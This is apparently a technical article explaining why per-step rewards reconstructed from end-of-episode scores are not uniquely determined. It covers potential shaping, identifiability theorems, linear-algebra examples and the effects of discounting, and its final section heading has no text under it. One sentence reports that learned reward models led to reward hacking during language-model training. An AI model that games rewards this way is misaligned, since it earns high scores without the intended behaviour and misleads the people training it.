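# Non-identifiability of per-step rewards reconstructed from episode returns

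## Episode returns and the per-step rewards behind them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller or a language model, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The textbook version assumes a reward after every action, but many tasks give only one score, at the end of a complete attempt. Some methods use many scored attempts to infer a reward for each step, such that the rewards along an attempt add up to its score. These inferred rewards are generally non-identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data would not determine them, because very different step rewards can add up to the same scores.

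### Basic definitions

The usual model of such a task is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward. A *policy* π(a | s) gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. An *episode*, or trajectory, is one complete run from a start state to an end, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, sₙ).

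The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, G(τ) = r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, and the return becomes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Setting γ = 1 gives the plain sum, the usual choice in theoretical work on end-of-episode scores. A *Markov reward* depends only on the current transition, r = r(s, a, s′).

Three further quantities measure how good a state or action is for an agent that follows π. The *Q-value* is the expected return from the current step onward when the agent takes action a in state s: Qπ(s, a) = E[rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + … | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]. The *value* of a state is the average of its Q-values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action: Vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Qπ(s, a). The *advantage* of an action is its Q-value minus that average: Advπ(s, a) = Qπ(s, a) − Vπ(s).

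Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, distinguish two kinds of training data. Each record contains states and actions, along with a reward for every step under process supervision or only the total reward, the return, under outcome supervision. A *decomposition* of outcome-supervised data assigns a reward to every step so that the rewards in each episode sum to its return.

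### Why a single score makes learning slow

In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) trained robots at the company Physical Intelligence to plug in an Ethernet cable and do three similar tasks. A human supervisor marks the end of each episode as a success or a failure. Success earns a reward of 1 at the last step, and every other step earns 0. The robot acts 50 times a second, so the delicate part of a task, which typically lasts 5 to 20 seconds, takes 250 to 1,000 steps, and a full task with grasping and positioning takes roughly 1,500 to 6,000. If the attempt fails because the connector catches on the edge of the port, the final 0 doesn't show which of those steps tilted it.

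The delay slows both standard ways of estimating Q-values. Temporal-difference learning updates the estimate for one step from the reward just received plus the estimate for the next step. If every reward before the end is 0, the early estimates stay uninformative until the final score has propagated back through the estimates in between. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved in *RUDDER* that the number of updates needed to correct the resulting error grows exponentially with the delay. Monte Carlo estimation averages the complete returns that followed an action, which avoids this step-by-step propagation. But each return also depends on chance events after the action, so the averages converge slowly.

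On the Ethernet task, two existing methods that choose one control step at a time failed to learn effectively. Xu and colleagues attributed this to value updates that could not carry the reward back over hundreds of steps. Their own method did learn. It chooses ten steps at once, so the reward has to pass back through only a tenth as many updates. A single-step version of their method could not reliably match the robot's starting policy. However, that version also had to use a different image encoder, and changing the encoder alone halved the rate of successful insertions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing ten steps at once.

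Language models produce even longer chains of actions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained on mathematics problems with a reward from a rule that checks the final answer, plus a reward for following the required format. Here each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, and the state is the question plus the tokens written so far. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of how language-model training assigns credit to single actions, gives an average of about 23,000 tokens per answer on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition. The model's training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to the same question and gives every token in an answer the same advantage, which is that answer's score minus the group average. Suppose one answer in a group of four is right and scores 1, and the rest score 0. Every token of the right answer then receives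 +0.75, including the tokens of any false start the model abandoned. If all four are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group, a weakness that *SWE-TRACE* (2026) also points out in training coding agents. For an agent that takes 100 turns and receives a pass-or-fail score, Zhang estimates that the signal-to-noise ratio per action is roughly 100 times worse than in a single-turn task.

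Learning from final scores can work even when it is slow. DeepSeek's model learned long chains of reasoning this way, and its developers chose not to use learned reward models for either outcomes or steps because they had seen such models lead to reward hacking (high scores without the intended behaviour). *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) argues that outcome-only training can suffice even for agents with long tasks. Its scores come from a suite of software tests. One variant, which the paper labels "dense", is the fraction of tests passed, which is a finer score but still one number for the whole episode.

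Theoretical results are also mixed. Jia and colleagues proved that, if a fixed dataset covers the relevant states and actions well, learning from totals is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to factors polynomial in the episode length. Learning from totals can be much harder when the agent has to gather its own data. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) constructed a two-step task in which the number of episodes needed grows exponentially with the number of reward parameters when the agent sees only totals, but polynomially when it sees step rewards.

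Even so, researchers have a strong incentive to seek step-level feedback. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, calls step-level feedback the field's central technical problem, because a single final reward becomes sparser and noisier per step as tasks get longer. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a value function for robots that fold laundry and make espresso, using episodes labelled by outcome. The function predicts how many steps remain until success, and they judged individual actions by how that prediction changed. The full method, which also uses human corrections, more than doubled the robots' throughput on some of the hardest tasks.

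Some per-step signals add to an episode's return instead of decomposing it. In *DenseReward*, Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score a robot's progress from camera images, then added its scores to the success reward. Over an episode, the added scores can total about 1, as much as the success reward, so a failed attempt that lingers near completion could in principle collect nearly as much as a quick success. Adding the scores may therefore change which behaviour earns the highest return.

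Return decomposition aims to learn per-step rewards that add up to each episode's return. *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2021) starts from the simplest form, in which a model r̂ assigns a number to each state and action, and training minimises the average of (G(τ) − Σₜ r̂(sₜ, aₜ))² over the recorded episodes. This suits scores that are sums, such as the distance a robot has run or the number of products made in an hour. Once r̂ fits the returns, any standard algorithm can learn from it as if the environment had provided those rewards.

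### A two-step example

A very small task is enough to show what the fit leaves open. From the start, action a leads to state A and action b leads to state B. In either state the agent then chooses L or R, and the episode ends. There is no chance involved and no discounting. Four episodes are possible, and each yields one equation:

| Episode | Return | Equation for the step rewards |
|---|---|---|
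| aL | 3 | r(start, a) + r(A, L) = 3 |
| aR | 1 | r(start, a) + r(A, R) = 1 |
| bL | 2 | r(start, b) + r(B, L) = 2 |
| bR | 0 | r(start, b) + r(B, R) = 0 |

The equations contain six unknowns. Pick any number c for r(start, a) and any number d for r(start, b), and the other four follow: r(A, L) = 3 − c, r(A, R) = 1 − c, r(B, L) = 2 − d and r(B, R) = −d. Two numbers therefore stay free. (Moving reward between steps in this way is a case of potential shaping, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to each step for some function Φ of the state.) Three of the infinitely many decompositions are:

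| Step reward | All at the end (c = 0, d = 0) | One point for a (c = 1, d = 0) | Two points for b (c = 0, d = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| r(start, a) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| r(start, b) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| r(A, L) | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| r(A, R) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| r(B, L) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| r(B, R) | 0 | 0 | −2 |

All three columns reproduce the four returns exactly, but they differ in the rewards for the first step. In the first column a and b have the same reward, in the second a has the larger one, and in the third b's is larger by two points. An agent that took the action with the larger immediate reward would choose b in the third column and could then reach a return of at most 2, when 3 was available. An agent that adds up the rewards from both steps chooses a and then L in every column, because the returns are the same and so the best policy is too.

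The Q-values at the start are also the same in all three columns, because each is an average of whole returns. For a policy that picks L or R with equal probability, Q(start, a) is 2 and Q(start, b) is 1. The value of state B is 1 in the first two columns but −1 in the third, because it excludes the reward from the first step.

Running more episodes does not help identify the per-step rewards. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, write each episode as a linear equation in the unknown rewards, with coefficients that count how often the episode visited each state-action pair. With the unknowns in the order of the table, episode aL has the coefficients (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0). Every later run of the tree repeats one of the same four rows, so it adds no information. Requiring the reward to be Markov does not help either, at least in this tree, because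 A and B can each be reached in only one way and the state therefore already determines the history.

A second set of returns on the same tree will serve as a hard case:

| Episode | Return |
|---|---|
| aL | 3 |
| aR | −5 |
| bL | 2 |
| bR | 2 |

### Too little data, noisy returns and ambiguity

Collecting more data does not remove this ambiguity. Suppose the agent has never tried bR. Then r(B, R) appears in no equation, and the return of that episode is unknown. Running the episode once determines its return, but c and d remain as free as before.

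Ren and colleagues treat the two problems as one. They call return decomposition ill-posed because there are far fewer episode labels than recorded steps, which suggests that more labels would fix it. They also expect the fitted rewards to be close to the true ones when the returns are sums of Markov rewards and the optimisation goes well. In the tree, the returns are exact sums and all four episodes are labelled, yet all three columns have a squared error of zero.

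Returns can also be noisy, which is a separate problem. A run of aL might score 2.6 one day and 3.4 the next. Chen and colleagues allow for this by requiring an outcome reward to equal the sum of the step rewards only on average. Software tests that pass on one run and fail on the next are a practical source of such noise, and *SWE-TRACE* treats them separately from weak credit assignment. Averaging over enough runs removes the noise. It does not correct a test suite that consistently accepts faulty code, but in that case the return itself is wrong, which is a problem for any method that uses it.

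The error bound of Efroni and colleagues allows for noise and shows that the two problems respond differently to data. Their estimator is a least-squares fit with a small penalty on large rewards. For combinations of step rewards that the episodes measure repeatedly, such as r(start, b) + r(B, L), the bound tightens as episodes accumulate. But raising r(start, b) by one and lowering both r(B, L) and r(B, R) by one changes no return, so the episodes provide no information about this shift. The penalty alone determines the estimate in that direction, and the bound never tightens.

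*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines the ambiguity that remains even when data are unlimited and exact. It treats a data source as a function f that maps a reward function to observations. If R is the true reward, the learner receives f(R), and every other reward R′ with f(R′) = f(R) fits just as well, "even in the limit of infinite data". In the tree, f maps six step rewards to four returns, and infinitely many sets of step rewards give the same four returns. This ambiguity is the third difficulty, and it is the subject here.

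This non-identifiability arises even when nothing is hidden from the agent. In the tree, the agent sees every state, action and return, and knows exactly where each action leads, but c and d are still free. Hidden information can also cause non-identifiability. Zhang shows that when a text log omits part of a language-model agent's situation, it may be impossible to tell from the log whether an action helped or hurt.

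## Exactly which rewards give the same returns

The returns of the two-step tree leave two numbers free, c and d. Skalse and colleagues showed that, in any task with a Markov reward, the exact returns of all possible episodes determine the reward except for potential shaping and the rewards on transitions that can never happen. If the reward may depend on the next state, the shaping leaves one free number for each reachable state, not counting the states where episodes start or end.

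### Potential shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999 as a way to change a reward function without changing which policies are best. For a function Φ of the state, called the *potential*, the shaped reward is

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The term added to each step's reward is the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the current state. The action does not appear in this term.

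Along an episode, most of these additions cancel. Over three steps, their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

Φ(s₁) and Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so they cancel. Over n steps the sum is γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), so only the first and last states matter. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this to a conservative force in physics, for which the energy needed to move between two points doesn't depend on the path. Without discounting, the potential is like altitude on a hike, where the climbs and descents add up to the final height minus the starting height on any trail.

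Shaping therefore leaves the return of a finite episode unchanged if Φ is 0 at both its first and its last state. Without the condition on the last state, returns can change. For example, if L in state A led to its own end state with potential 1, the return of aL would rise from 3 to 4 while the other returns stayed the same. Skalse and colleagues rule this out by requiring Φ = 0 at every terminal state. In an endless task with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to zero, so only the potential of the start state can change the return.

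### The theorem

Skalse and colleagues' Theorem 3.7 shows that potential shaping is the only way to change the reward on transitions that can happen without changing any return. Two Markov rewards R and R′ give every possible episode the same return if and only if

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

on every reachable transition, for some potential Φ that is 0 at every start state and every terminal state. A transition is *reachable* if it belongs to at least one possible episode. On unreachable transitions, R and R′ may differ in any way at all.

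In the tree, the start and the end both have potential 0, so only Φ(A) and Φ(B) can vary. Shaping the decomposition that puts all the reward at the end changes the reward for a to Φ(A) and lowers both rewards in state A by Φ(A). It also changes the reward for b to Φ(B) and lowers both rewards in state B by Φ(B). So c is Φ(A) and d is Φ(B), and the column that gives two points to b has Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 2.

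Unreachable transitions are different from transitions that nobody has tried. If the reward may depend on the next state, the tree also has a value r(start, a, B) for taking a and landing in B. Action a always leads to A, so this value doesn't affect the return of any episode. The episode bR can happen even if nobody has tried it, and the theorem assumes that the learner already knows the return of every possible episode.

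Skalse and colleagues assume finitely many states and actions, a discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1, and infinite episodes. In this setting, an episode that ends is one that reaches a terminal state and stays there, collecting a reward of 0 at every step. The same proof works for γ = 1 if the agent can finish from every state it can reach and the learner counts only finished episodes. If the step rewards are random, the theorem applies to their averages. Randomness adds a further ambiguity, since many distributions have the same average.

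### The proof

The cancellation above proves that shaping with Φ = 0 at the start and the end leaves every return unchanged. The converse is harder to prove, because it requires showing that no other change to the rewards leaves every return unchanged.

Suppose R and R′ give every possible episode the same return, and let D = R′ − R. The discounted sum of D is then 0 along every episode. Pick a reachable state s, an opening that leads from a start state to s in n steps, and a continuation from s to the end. Joined together they form one episode, so

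D(opening) + γⁿ D(continuation) = 0,

and therefore D(continuation) = −D(opening)/γⁿ.

If we keep the opening but change the continuation, the right-hand side stays the same, so the new continuation has the same sum as the old one. All continuations from s therefore have the same sum, C(s). Because the rewards are Markov, D on the continuation is the same however the agent reached s, so C(s) doesn't depend on the opening either. With history-dependent rewards, the sum could be different for each way of reaching s.

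Next, follow a single transition from s to s′ and then any continuation from s′. Together they form a continuation from s, so C(s) = D(s, a, s′) + γC(s′). Define Φ(s) = −C(s) and rearrange:

D(s, a, s′) = C(s) − γC(s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is the shaping term. At a start state, the opening can be empty, so the continuation is a whole episode and sums to 0, and Φ = 0. At a terminal state, nothing is left to sum, so Φ = 0 there too, which completes the proof.

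For example, subtracting the tree's first column from its third gives a D of 2 for action b, −2 for both actions in B, and 0 everywhere else. D sums to −2 over every continuation from B and to 0 over every continuation from A, so Φ(B) = 2 and Φ(A) = 0.

Skalse and colleagues prove a slightly more general version, in which every return is lower under R′ than under R by the same constant k. The same steps give Φ = k at every start state. If a learner knew the returns only up to an unknown constant, the reward would therefore have one more free parameter, k.

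Jenner and colleagues prove a closely related result. They call a reward conservative if its discounted sum over an endless trajectory depends only on the trajectory's first state, and they show that the conservative rewards are exactly the shaping terms of bounded potentials. Their condition must hold for trajectories from every state, whereas Skalse and colleagues need a condition only on episodes from the start states, because their proof extends it to every other reachable state.

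### What the returns do determine

The theorem also shows which facts about the step rewards a learner can recover. A quantity is recoverable if shaping cannot change it.

The shaping term doesn't depend on the action, so it changes the rewards of two actions by the same amount if both lead from the same state to the same next state. The returns therefore determine the difference between those rewards. In the tree, L and R both lead from A to the end, and r(A, L) exceeds r(A, R) by 2 in all three columns. Actions a and b lead to different states, so the difference between their rewards can be any number without changing the returns.

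The same reasoning covers longer routes. If two routes connect the same two states in the same number of steps, shaping changes their discounted totals equally, and the returns determine the difference between the totals. Without discounting, this holds even if the routes differ in length. For example, a delivery robot might circle the block once or twice before it enters a building. If the two episodes are otherwise identical, the difference between their returns is the total reward of one lap, but the returns don't determine how that total is divided among the streets.

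With discounting, exact returns do not determine even the reward for a step that leaves the state unchanged. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose the robot reaches a door in one step, may wait there for any number of steps, and then enters, which ends the episode. Set Φ(door) = 10. Shaping adds 9 to the step that reaches the door, subtracts 1 from every step of waiting, and subtracts 10 from entering. If the robot enters at once, the discounted changes sum to 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. If it waits one step first, they sum to 9 − 0.9 × 1 − 0.81 × 10 = 0, and longer waits also give 0. A learner therefore cannot tell from exact discounted returns whether the reward for each step of waiting is −1 or 0. With γ = 1 it could, because each extra step of waiting would change the return by exactly that reward.

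### The same result in linear algebra

The visit counts that Efroni and colleagues use as coefficients form a matrix N, with one row per episode and one column per state-action pair. Call the list of unknown step rewards r and the list of returns G. Then

N r = G.

If returns are discounted, a visit at step t contributes γᵗ to the entry instead of 1.

The *null space* of N is the set of all lists v for which N v = 0. Adding such a v to a solution gives another solution, since N(r + v) = N r + N v = G. Conversely, the difference between any two solutions lies in the null space. The null space is therefore the whole ambiguity, and the D of the proof is one of its members. For the tree, the matrix and two members of its null space are:

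| | r(start, a) | r(start, b) | r(A, L) | r(A, R) | r(B, L) | r(B, R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode aL | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Episode aR | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Episode bL | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Episode bR | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shaping with Φ(A) = 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaping with Φ(B) = 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Each shaping row belongs to the null space because multiplying it entry by entry with any episode row and adding the products gives 0. None of the four episode rows is a combination of the others, so they give four independent equations, which leave two of the six unknowns free. Every other member of the null space is a combination of the two shaping rows.

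The same multiplication shows whether the returns determine a given quantity. They determine the difference r(A, L) − r(A, R), because the product of its weights (0, 0, 1, −1, 0, 0) with each shaping row is 0. They don't determine r(start, a), because the product of its weights (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) with the first shaping row is 1.

The null space depends only on which episodes are in the data, not on their returns. The hard case, with returns 3, −5, 2 and 2, is therefore exactly as ambiguous as the original tree. If the episode bR is missing from the data, the matrix loses a row and the null space gains a third direction, in which only r(B, R) changes.

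We can also count the free numbers without writing out the matrix. Different potentials produce different shaping terms, because the potential is 0 at the start, so the term on the first transition determines the potential of the second state, the next term determines that of the third, and so on. If the reward may depend on the next state, there is therefore one free number for each reachable state that is neither a start state nor a terminal state. A maze with one entrance, one exit and 500 other reachable squares has 500 free numbers, however many episodes the agent runs.

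### What the reward may depend on

So far the reward could depend on the state, the action and the next state. Many methods learn a reward r(s, a) that ignores the next state, as in the least-squares fit of the previous section. Skalse and colleagues point out that this restriction can reduce the ambiguity but never increase it, because it only removes candidate rewards. How much it helps depends on the task. It doesn't help in the original tree, where each action has only one possible result, so the next state adds no information.

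Chance changes this. Suppose the agent has only action a at the start, and a leads at random to A or B. The returns are as before: 3 or 1 after landing in A, depending on whether the agent then chooses L or R, and 2 or 0 after landing in B. If the reward may depend on the next state, landing in A and landing in B have separate rewards, and Φ(A) and Φ(B) are both free. If it may not, then r(start, a) is a single number c, whichever state follows. Shaping would add Φ(A) to it in one case and Φ(B) in the other, so the two potentials must be equal. The solution is

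r(A, L) = 3 − c, r(A, R) = 1 − c, r(B, L) = 2 − c, r(B, R) = −c.

Only c is still free, and r(A, L) now exceeds r(B, L) by exactly 1, a difference that the original tree left open. This doesn't depend on how often an attempt lands in B. A one-in-a-thousand chance ties the potentials together just as a one-in-two chance does, although the learner would need more episodes to see it.

These ties can spread through a task. If one action can lead to A or B and another can lead to B or C, then A, B and C must all have the same potential. If an action can end the episode, its other possible results must also have potential 0, because the end does. For example, suppose a machine may break down at any step, which ends the episode. With a reward r(s, a), every potential is then 0 and the returns determine every step reward. When an episode ends after one step, its return is that step's reward. Episodes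 that end after two steps then determine the second reward, and so on.

However, this conclusion depends on the restriction being correct. If a breakdown itself subtracts 5 points, the true reward depends on the next state. The machine's one-step episodes then include this penalty, and a learner who assumed r(s, a) would attribute it to the preceding action. Skalse and colleagues note more generally that leaving out the next state amounts to assuming that the true reward doesn't vary with it, which may or may not be justified.

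The Markov assumption is a restriction too. It made no difference in the original tree, but suppose that a and b both lead to the same state M, where the agent chooses L or R. A Markov reward then has four unknowns, and the returns 3, 1, 2 and 0 give

r(start, a) = c, r(start, b) = c − 1, r(M, L) = 3 − c, r(M, R) = 1 − c.

One number is free instead of two, and the learner can infer that a earns one point more than b. If the reward may also depend on the first action, M splits back into A and B, and two numbers are free again.

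In the hard case, the merged tree has no solution. Choosing L instead of R raises the return by 8 after a, from −5 to 3, but makes no difference after b. A Markov reward has a single value for r(M, L) − r(M, R), which cannot be both 8 and 0. The theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that some Markov reward produced the returns. Making the reward depend on less can therefore remove free numbers, but it can also remove every exact decomposition. A reward that depended only on the current state could not fit the original tree, where aL and aR pass through the same two states before the end but return 3 and 1.

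### When the state is the whole text

When a language model's state is the whole text so far, two different beginnings never lead to the same state, and adding a token has only one possible result. The potential of each unfinished text can therefore be any number, chosen independently of the others.

A small example has texts of three tokens, each 0 or 1. The reward for a token depends on the token and the text before it, so there are 2 unknown rewards at the first position, 4 at the second and 8 at the third, or 14 in total. Each of the 8 finished texts gives one equation, which sets the sum of its three rewards equal to its return. These equations are independent because each contains a last-token reward that appears in no other. That leaves 14 − 8 = 6 free numbers, which are the potentials of the unfinished texts 0, 1, 00, 01, 10 and 11. The empty text is the start state, so its potential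 is fixed at 0.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give a construction that shows how these numbers arise. They study rewards learned from people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. One popular method, direct preference optimization, trains a language model on such choices without a separate reward model, and the reward it implies for a response is a sum over tokens. They prove that this form does not limit which whole-response scores are possible, provided that the features used to score the text distinguish its prefixes (the beginnings of the text, up to each token). The construction gives every prefix a number h, with h = 0 for the empty prefix and h equal to the score for the complete response. Each token's reward is the h of the prefix that ends with that token minus the h of the prefix just before it.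 The intermediate values cancel when the rewards are added, so the sum is the score.

If a grader scores only complete texts, h can take any value on unfinished texts, where it is the potential Φ. Suppose that 011 scores 1. Setting h(0) = 0.25 and h(01) = 0.5 gives its three tokens rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Setting h(0) = −4 and h(01) = 10 gives −4, 14 and −9. Both sets add up to 1. If 010 scores 0, its last token receives −0.5 under the first choice and −10 under the second, in both cases one point less than the last token of 011. The returns determine nothing about single tokens except this difference between last tokens that follow the same beginning. Earlier tokens can have any rewards, because the last token's reward brings the total to the score.

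In general, with V possible tokens and texts of n tokens, there are V + V² + … + Vⁿ unknowns and Vⁿ equations, so V + V² + … + Vⁿ⁻¹ numbers stay free. For large V this is only about one in V of the unknowns, because most are last-token rewards. But the rewards within a single answer are much more ambiguous than that share suggests. In an answer of 23,000 tokens, the average length in Zhang's example, 22,999 of the rewards could be anything. A false start halfway through could have a large positive reward or a large negative one, even with the exact score of every possible answer.

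A reward that depends on less than the whole text leaves less freedom but can fit fewer scores. For three binary tokens:

| The reward for a token may depend on | Unknowns | Free numbers | Scores it can fit exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The token and all the text before it | 14 | 6 | Any eight scores |
| The token and its position | 6 | 2 | Sums of one contribution per position |
| The token alone | 2 | 0 | Scores that change by a fixed amount for each extra 1 |

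Efroni and colleagues use both a visit record that separates time steps and one that merges them. Separating them corresponds to the middle row of the table. The two free numbers in that row are potentials that depend only on position. One moves a bonus between the first and second tokens of every text, and the other between the second and third. Merging the time steps corresponds to the last row, where a token earns the same reward in every position. The text 000 returns three times the reward for a 0, and 111 returns three times the reward for a 1, so the learner can recover both rewards. But a grader that gives 1 to 011 and 0 to the other seven texts, like an answer checker that accepts only one solution, fits neither row. Only a reward that depends on the whole text can reproduce its scores exactly, and that reward has six free numbers.

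## When equal returns guarantee the same best policies

In the three-token example, six numbers remain undetermined even when the learner knows every text's score, but they do not affect which text scores highest. More generally, a learner that compares policies only by their expected returns can use any exact decomposition. Arjona-Medina and colleagues proved this for rewards that may depend on the whole history of an episode, but their theorem has conditions that some ordinary training choices violate.

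### Return equivalence

The theorem concerns *sequence-Markov decision processes*, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action, but the reward may depend on anything that happened earlier in the episode. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2019) gives the example of an agent that is rewarded for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. If the state records only current requests and deliveries, the same action in the same state sometimes earns the reward and sometimes doesn't.

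Two such processes are *return-equivalent* if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. They are *strictly return-equivalent* if every episode also has the same expected return in both. An episode has an expected return because its rewards may be random. A *reward redistribution* spreads each episode's return, or its expected value, over the steps without changing the sum. The process with redistributed rewards is strictly return-equivalent to the original.

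The two definitions can give different results when chance is involved. Suppose action a leads to A or B with equal probability. If we add 1 to the return of every episode that passes through A and subtract 1 from every episode that passes through B, the returns of these episodes change. Each policy's expected return stays the same, because no policy can influence whether a leads to A or B.

### The theorem and its proof

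Theorem 1 of Arjona-Medina and colleagues states that redistributing the reward does not change which policies are optimal. The proof is short. The probability P(τ | π) that policy π produces episode τ depends on the policy and the transitions, but not on the rewards. If G and G′ are the returns before and after the redistribution, then G(τ) = G′(τ) for every episode, and so

J(π) = Σ P(τ | π) G(τ) = Σ P(τ | π) G′(τ) = J′(π),

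where J(π) is the expected return of π and the sums run over all episodes. Every policy keeps its expected return, so the policy with the highest one is still the best. The whole ranking of policies stays the same too, including the gaps between them.

This argument does not require a Markov reward. When a and b both lead to M, no Markov reward fits the hard case, but a reward that depends on the first action can. By the theorem, aL, whose return is 3, is the best choice under every such reward that fits.

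The proof also works if the agent cannot see the full state, because the probabilities of its observations then become part of P(τ | π). *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves this version for a single agent, and *Agent-Temporal Attention for Reward Redistribution in Episodic Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Ramasubramanian and Poovendran, 2022) proves it for teams.

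Arjona-Medina and colleagues consider only Markov policies, which choose actions from the current state alone. This restriction is unnecessary under strict return equivalence, but it can matter under plain return equivalence. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the agent reaches M by a or by b, and a change to the rewards adds 1 to aL and subtracts 1 from bL. A Markov policy is equally likely to pick L after a as after b, so the changes cancel on average. A policy that remembers how it reached M can pick L after a and R after b, in which case the change raises its expected return by half a point.

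The best policies also stay the same if a strictly increasing function transforms every policy's expected return, so exact equality isn't necessary. But applying such a function to the returns of single episodes can change the best policy. For example, suppose one policy always gets a return of 2, and another gets 0 or 3 with equal probability, for an average of 1.5. The first policy is better, but squaring each episode's return makes the second better, with an average of 4.5 against 4.

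### Sums must match on every possible episode

A model that fits all the recorded returns exactly may still mispredict the returns of unrecorded episodes. Take the original tree, with returns 3, 1, 2 and 0 for aL, aR, bL and bR, and suppose the data lack bR. A model could put all the reward at the end and set r(B, R) to 5. It would fit the three recorded returns but predict 5 for bR. An agent that maximized the model's rewards would choose b and then R, the episode with the lowest actual return.

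Trying bR once would expose this error. An underestimate can last longer. Suppose the data lack aL instead, and the model sets r(A, L) to −4. The agent then ranks bL best, with a return of 2, and has no reason to try aL, which returns 3.

One way to avoid the problem is to use the actual return of each new episode. In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026), a language-model agent holds conversations that receive one score at the end. Each turn receives the change in a potential that is 0 at the start and end of the conversation. The final turn therefore receives the score minus the credit given to earlier turns, so the rewards sum to the score no matter how poor the potential is.

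Another way is to split the return using weights that add up to 1. *RREDCoT* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) scores the segments of a language model's reasoning, then normalises the scores to get each segment's share of the reward. Without normalisation, an answer's length could affect its total reward. For example, if every segment of a correct answer earned 0.1, an answer with 10 segments would return 1 and one with 30 would return 3. Training would then favour longer answers.

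### Discounting after redistribution

Arjona-Medina and colleagues assume episodes of finite length and no discounting. Many standard algorithms discount by default, and discounting can reverse a preference even when the undiscounted sums are exactly right.

Suppose routes X and Y both take three steps, with returns of 1 and 1.05. A redistribution puts X's reward on its first step and Y's on its third. Y still has the higher total, but a learner with γ = 0.9 multiplies a reward on the third step by 0.9² = 0.81, so Y is worth 0.8505 and X is worth 1.

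| Placement of the rewards | γ | Value of X | Value of Y | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any placement with the right sums | 1 | 1 | 1.05 | Y |
| Both on the third step | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.8505 | Y |
| X on the first step, Y on the third | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8505 | X |
| X moved to the first step by shaping with γ = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.8505 | Y |

The preference reverses in favour of X because discounting is combined with an undiscounted redistribution. Discounting alone does not cause the reversal, since Y is still preferred if both rewards arrive on the third step. With a discount factor closer to 1, the reversal still occurs but needs a longer gap between the two rewards. A gap of five steps is enough with γ = 0.99, and 49 steps with γ = 0.999.

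Potential shaping avoids the reversal if it uses the same γ as the learner. Suppose X has a reward of 1 on the third step, and let x₁ and x₂ be the states after its first and second steps. To move the reward to the first step, set Φ(x₂) = 1 and Φ(x₁) = 0.9. The reward on the third step is then 1 − Φ(x₂) = 0, the reward on the second is 0.9Φ(x₂) − Φ(x₁) = 0, and the reward on the first is 0.9Φ(x₁) = 0.81. Shaping has multiplied the reward by 0.9², which is the discount that no longer applies now that the reward comes two steps earlier. Conversely, Wang and colleagues divide a reward by γᵏ when they delay it by k steps.

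The shaping term must use the same discount factor as the learner. If the term were Φ(next state) − Φ(state), without γ, a potential of 10 at both x₁ and x₂ would add 10 to the first step and subtract 10 from the third. These changes cancel in an undiscounted sum, but with γ = 0.9 they would raise the learner's discounted return for route X by 10 − 8.1 = 1.9.

The same principle applies to redistributions that don't use a potential. *Exploiting the Flexibility of LLM Inference for Frequency Regulation Service* (2026) cuts each episode into segments and proves that every policy keeps its value if the redistribution preserves the discounted sum within each segment. Some methods divide up an already discounted return. Their step rewards should be summed without discounting, and *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) warns that applying γ again would "double-discount" them. Ielanskyi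 and colleagues note that training language models to reason normally uses γ = 1, so the issue rarely arises there.

### Small errors can change the best policy

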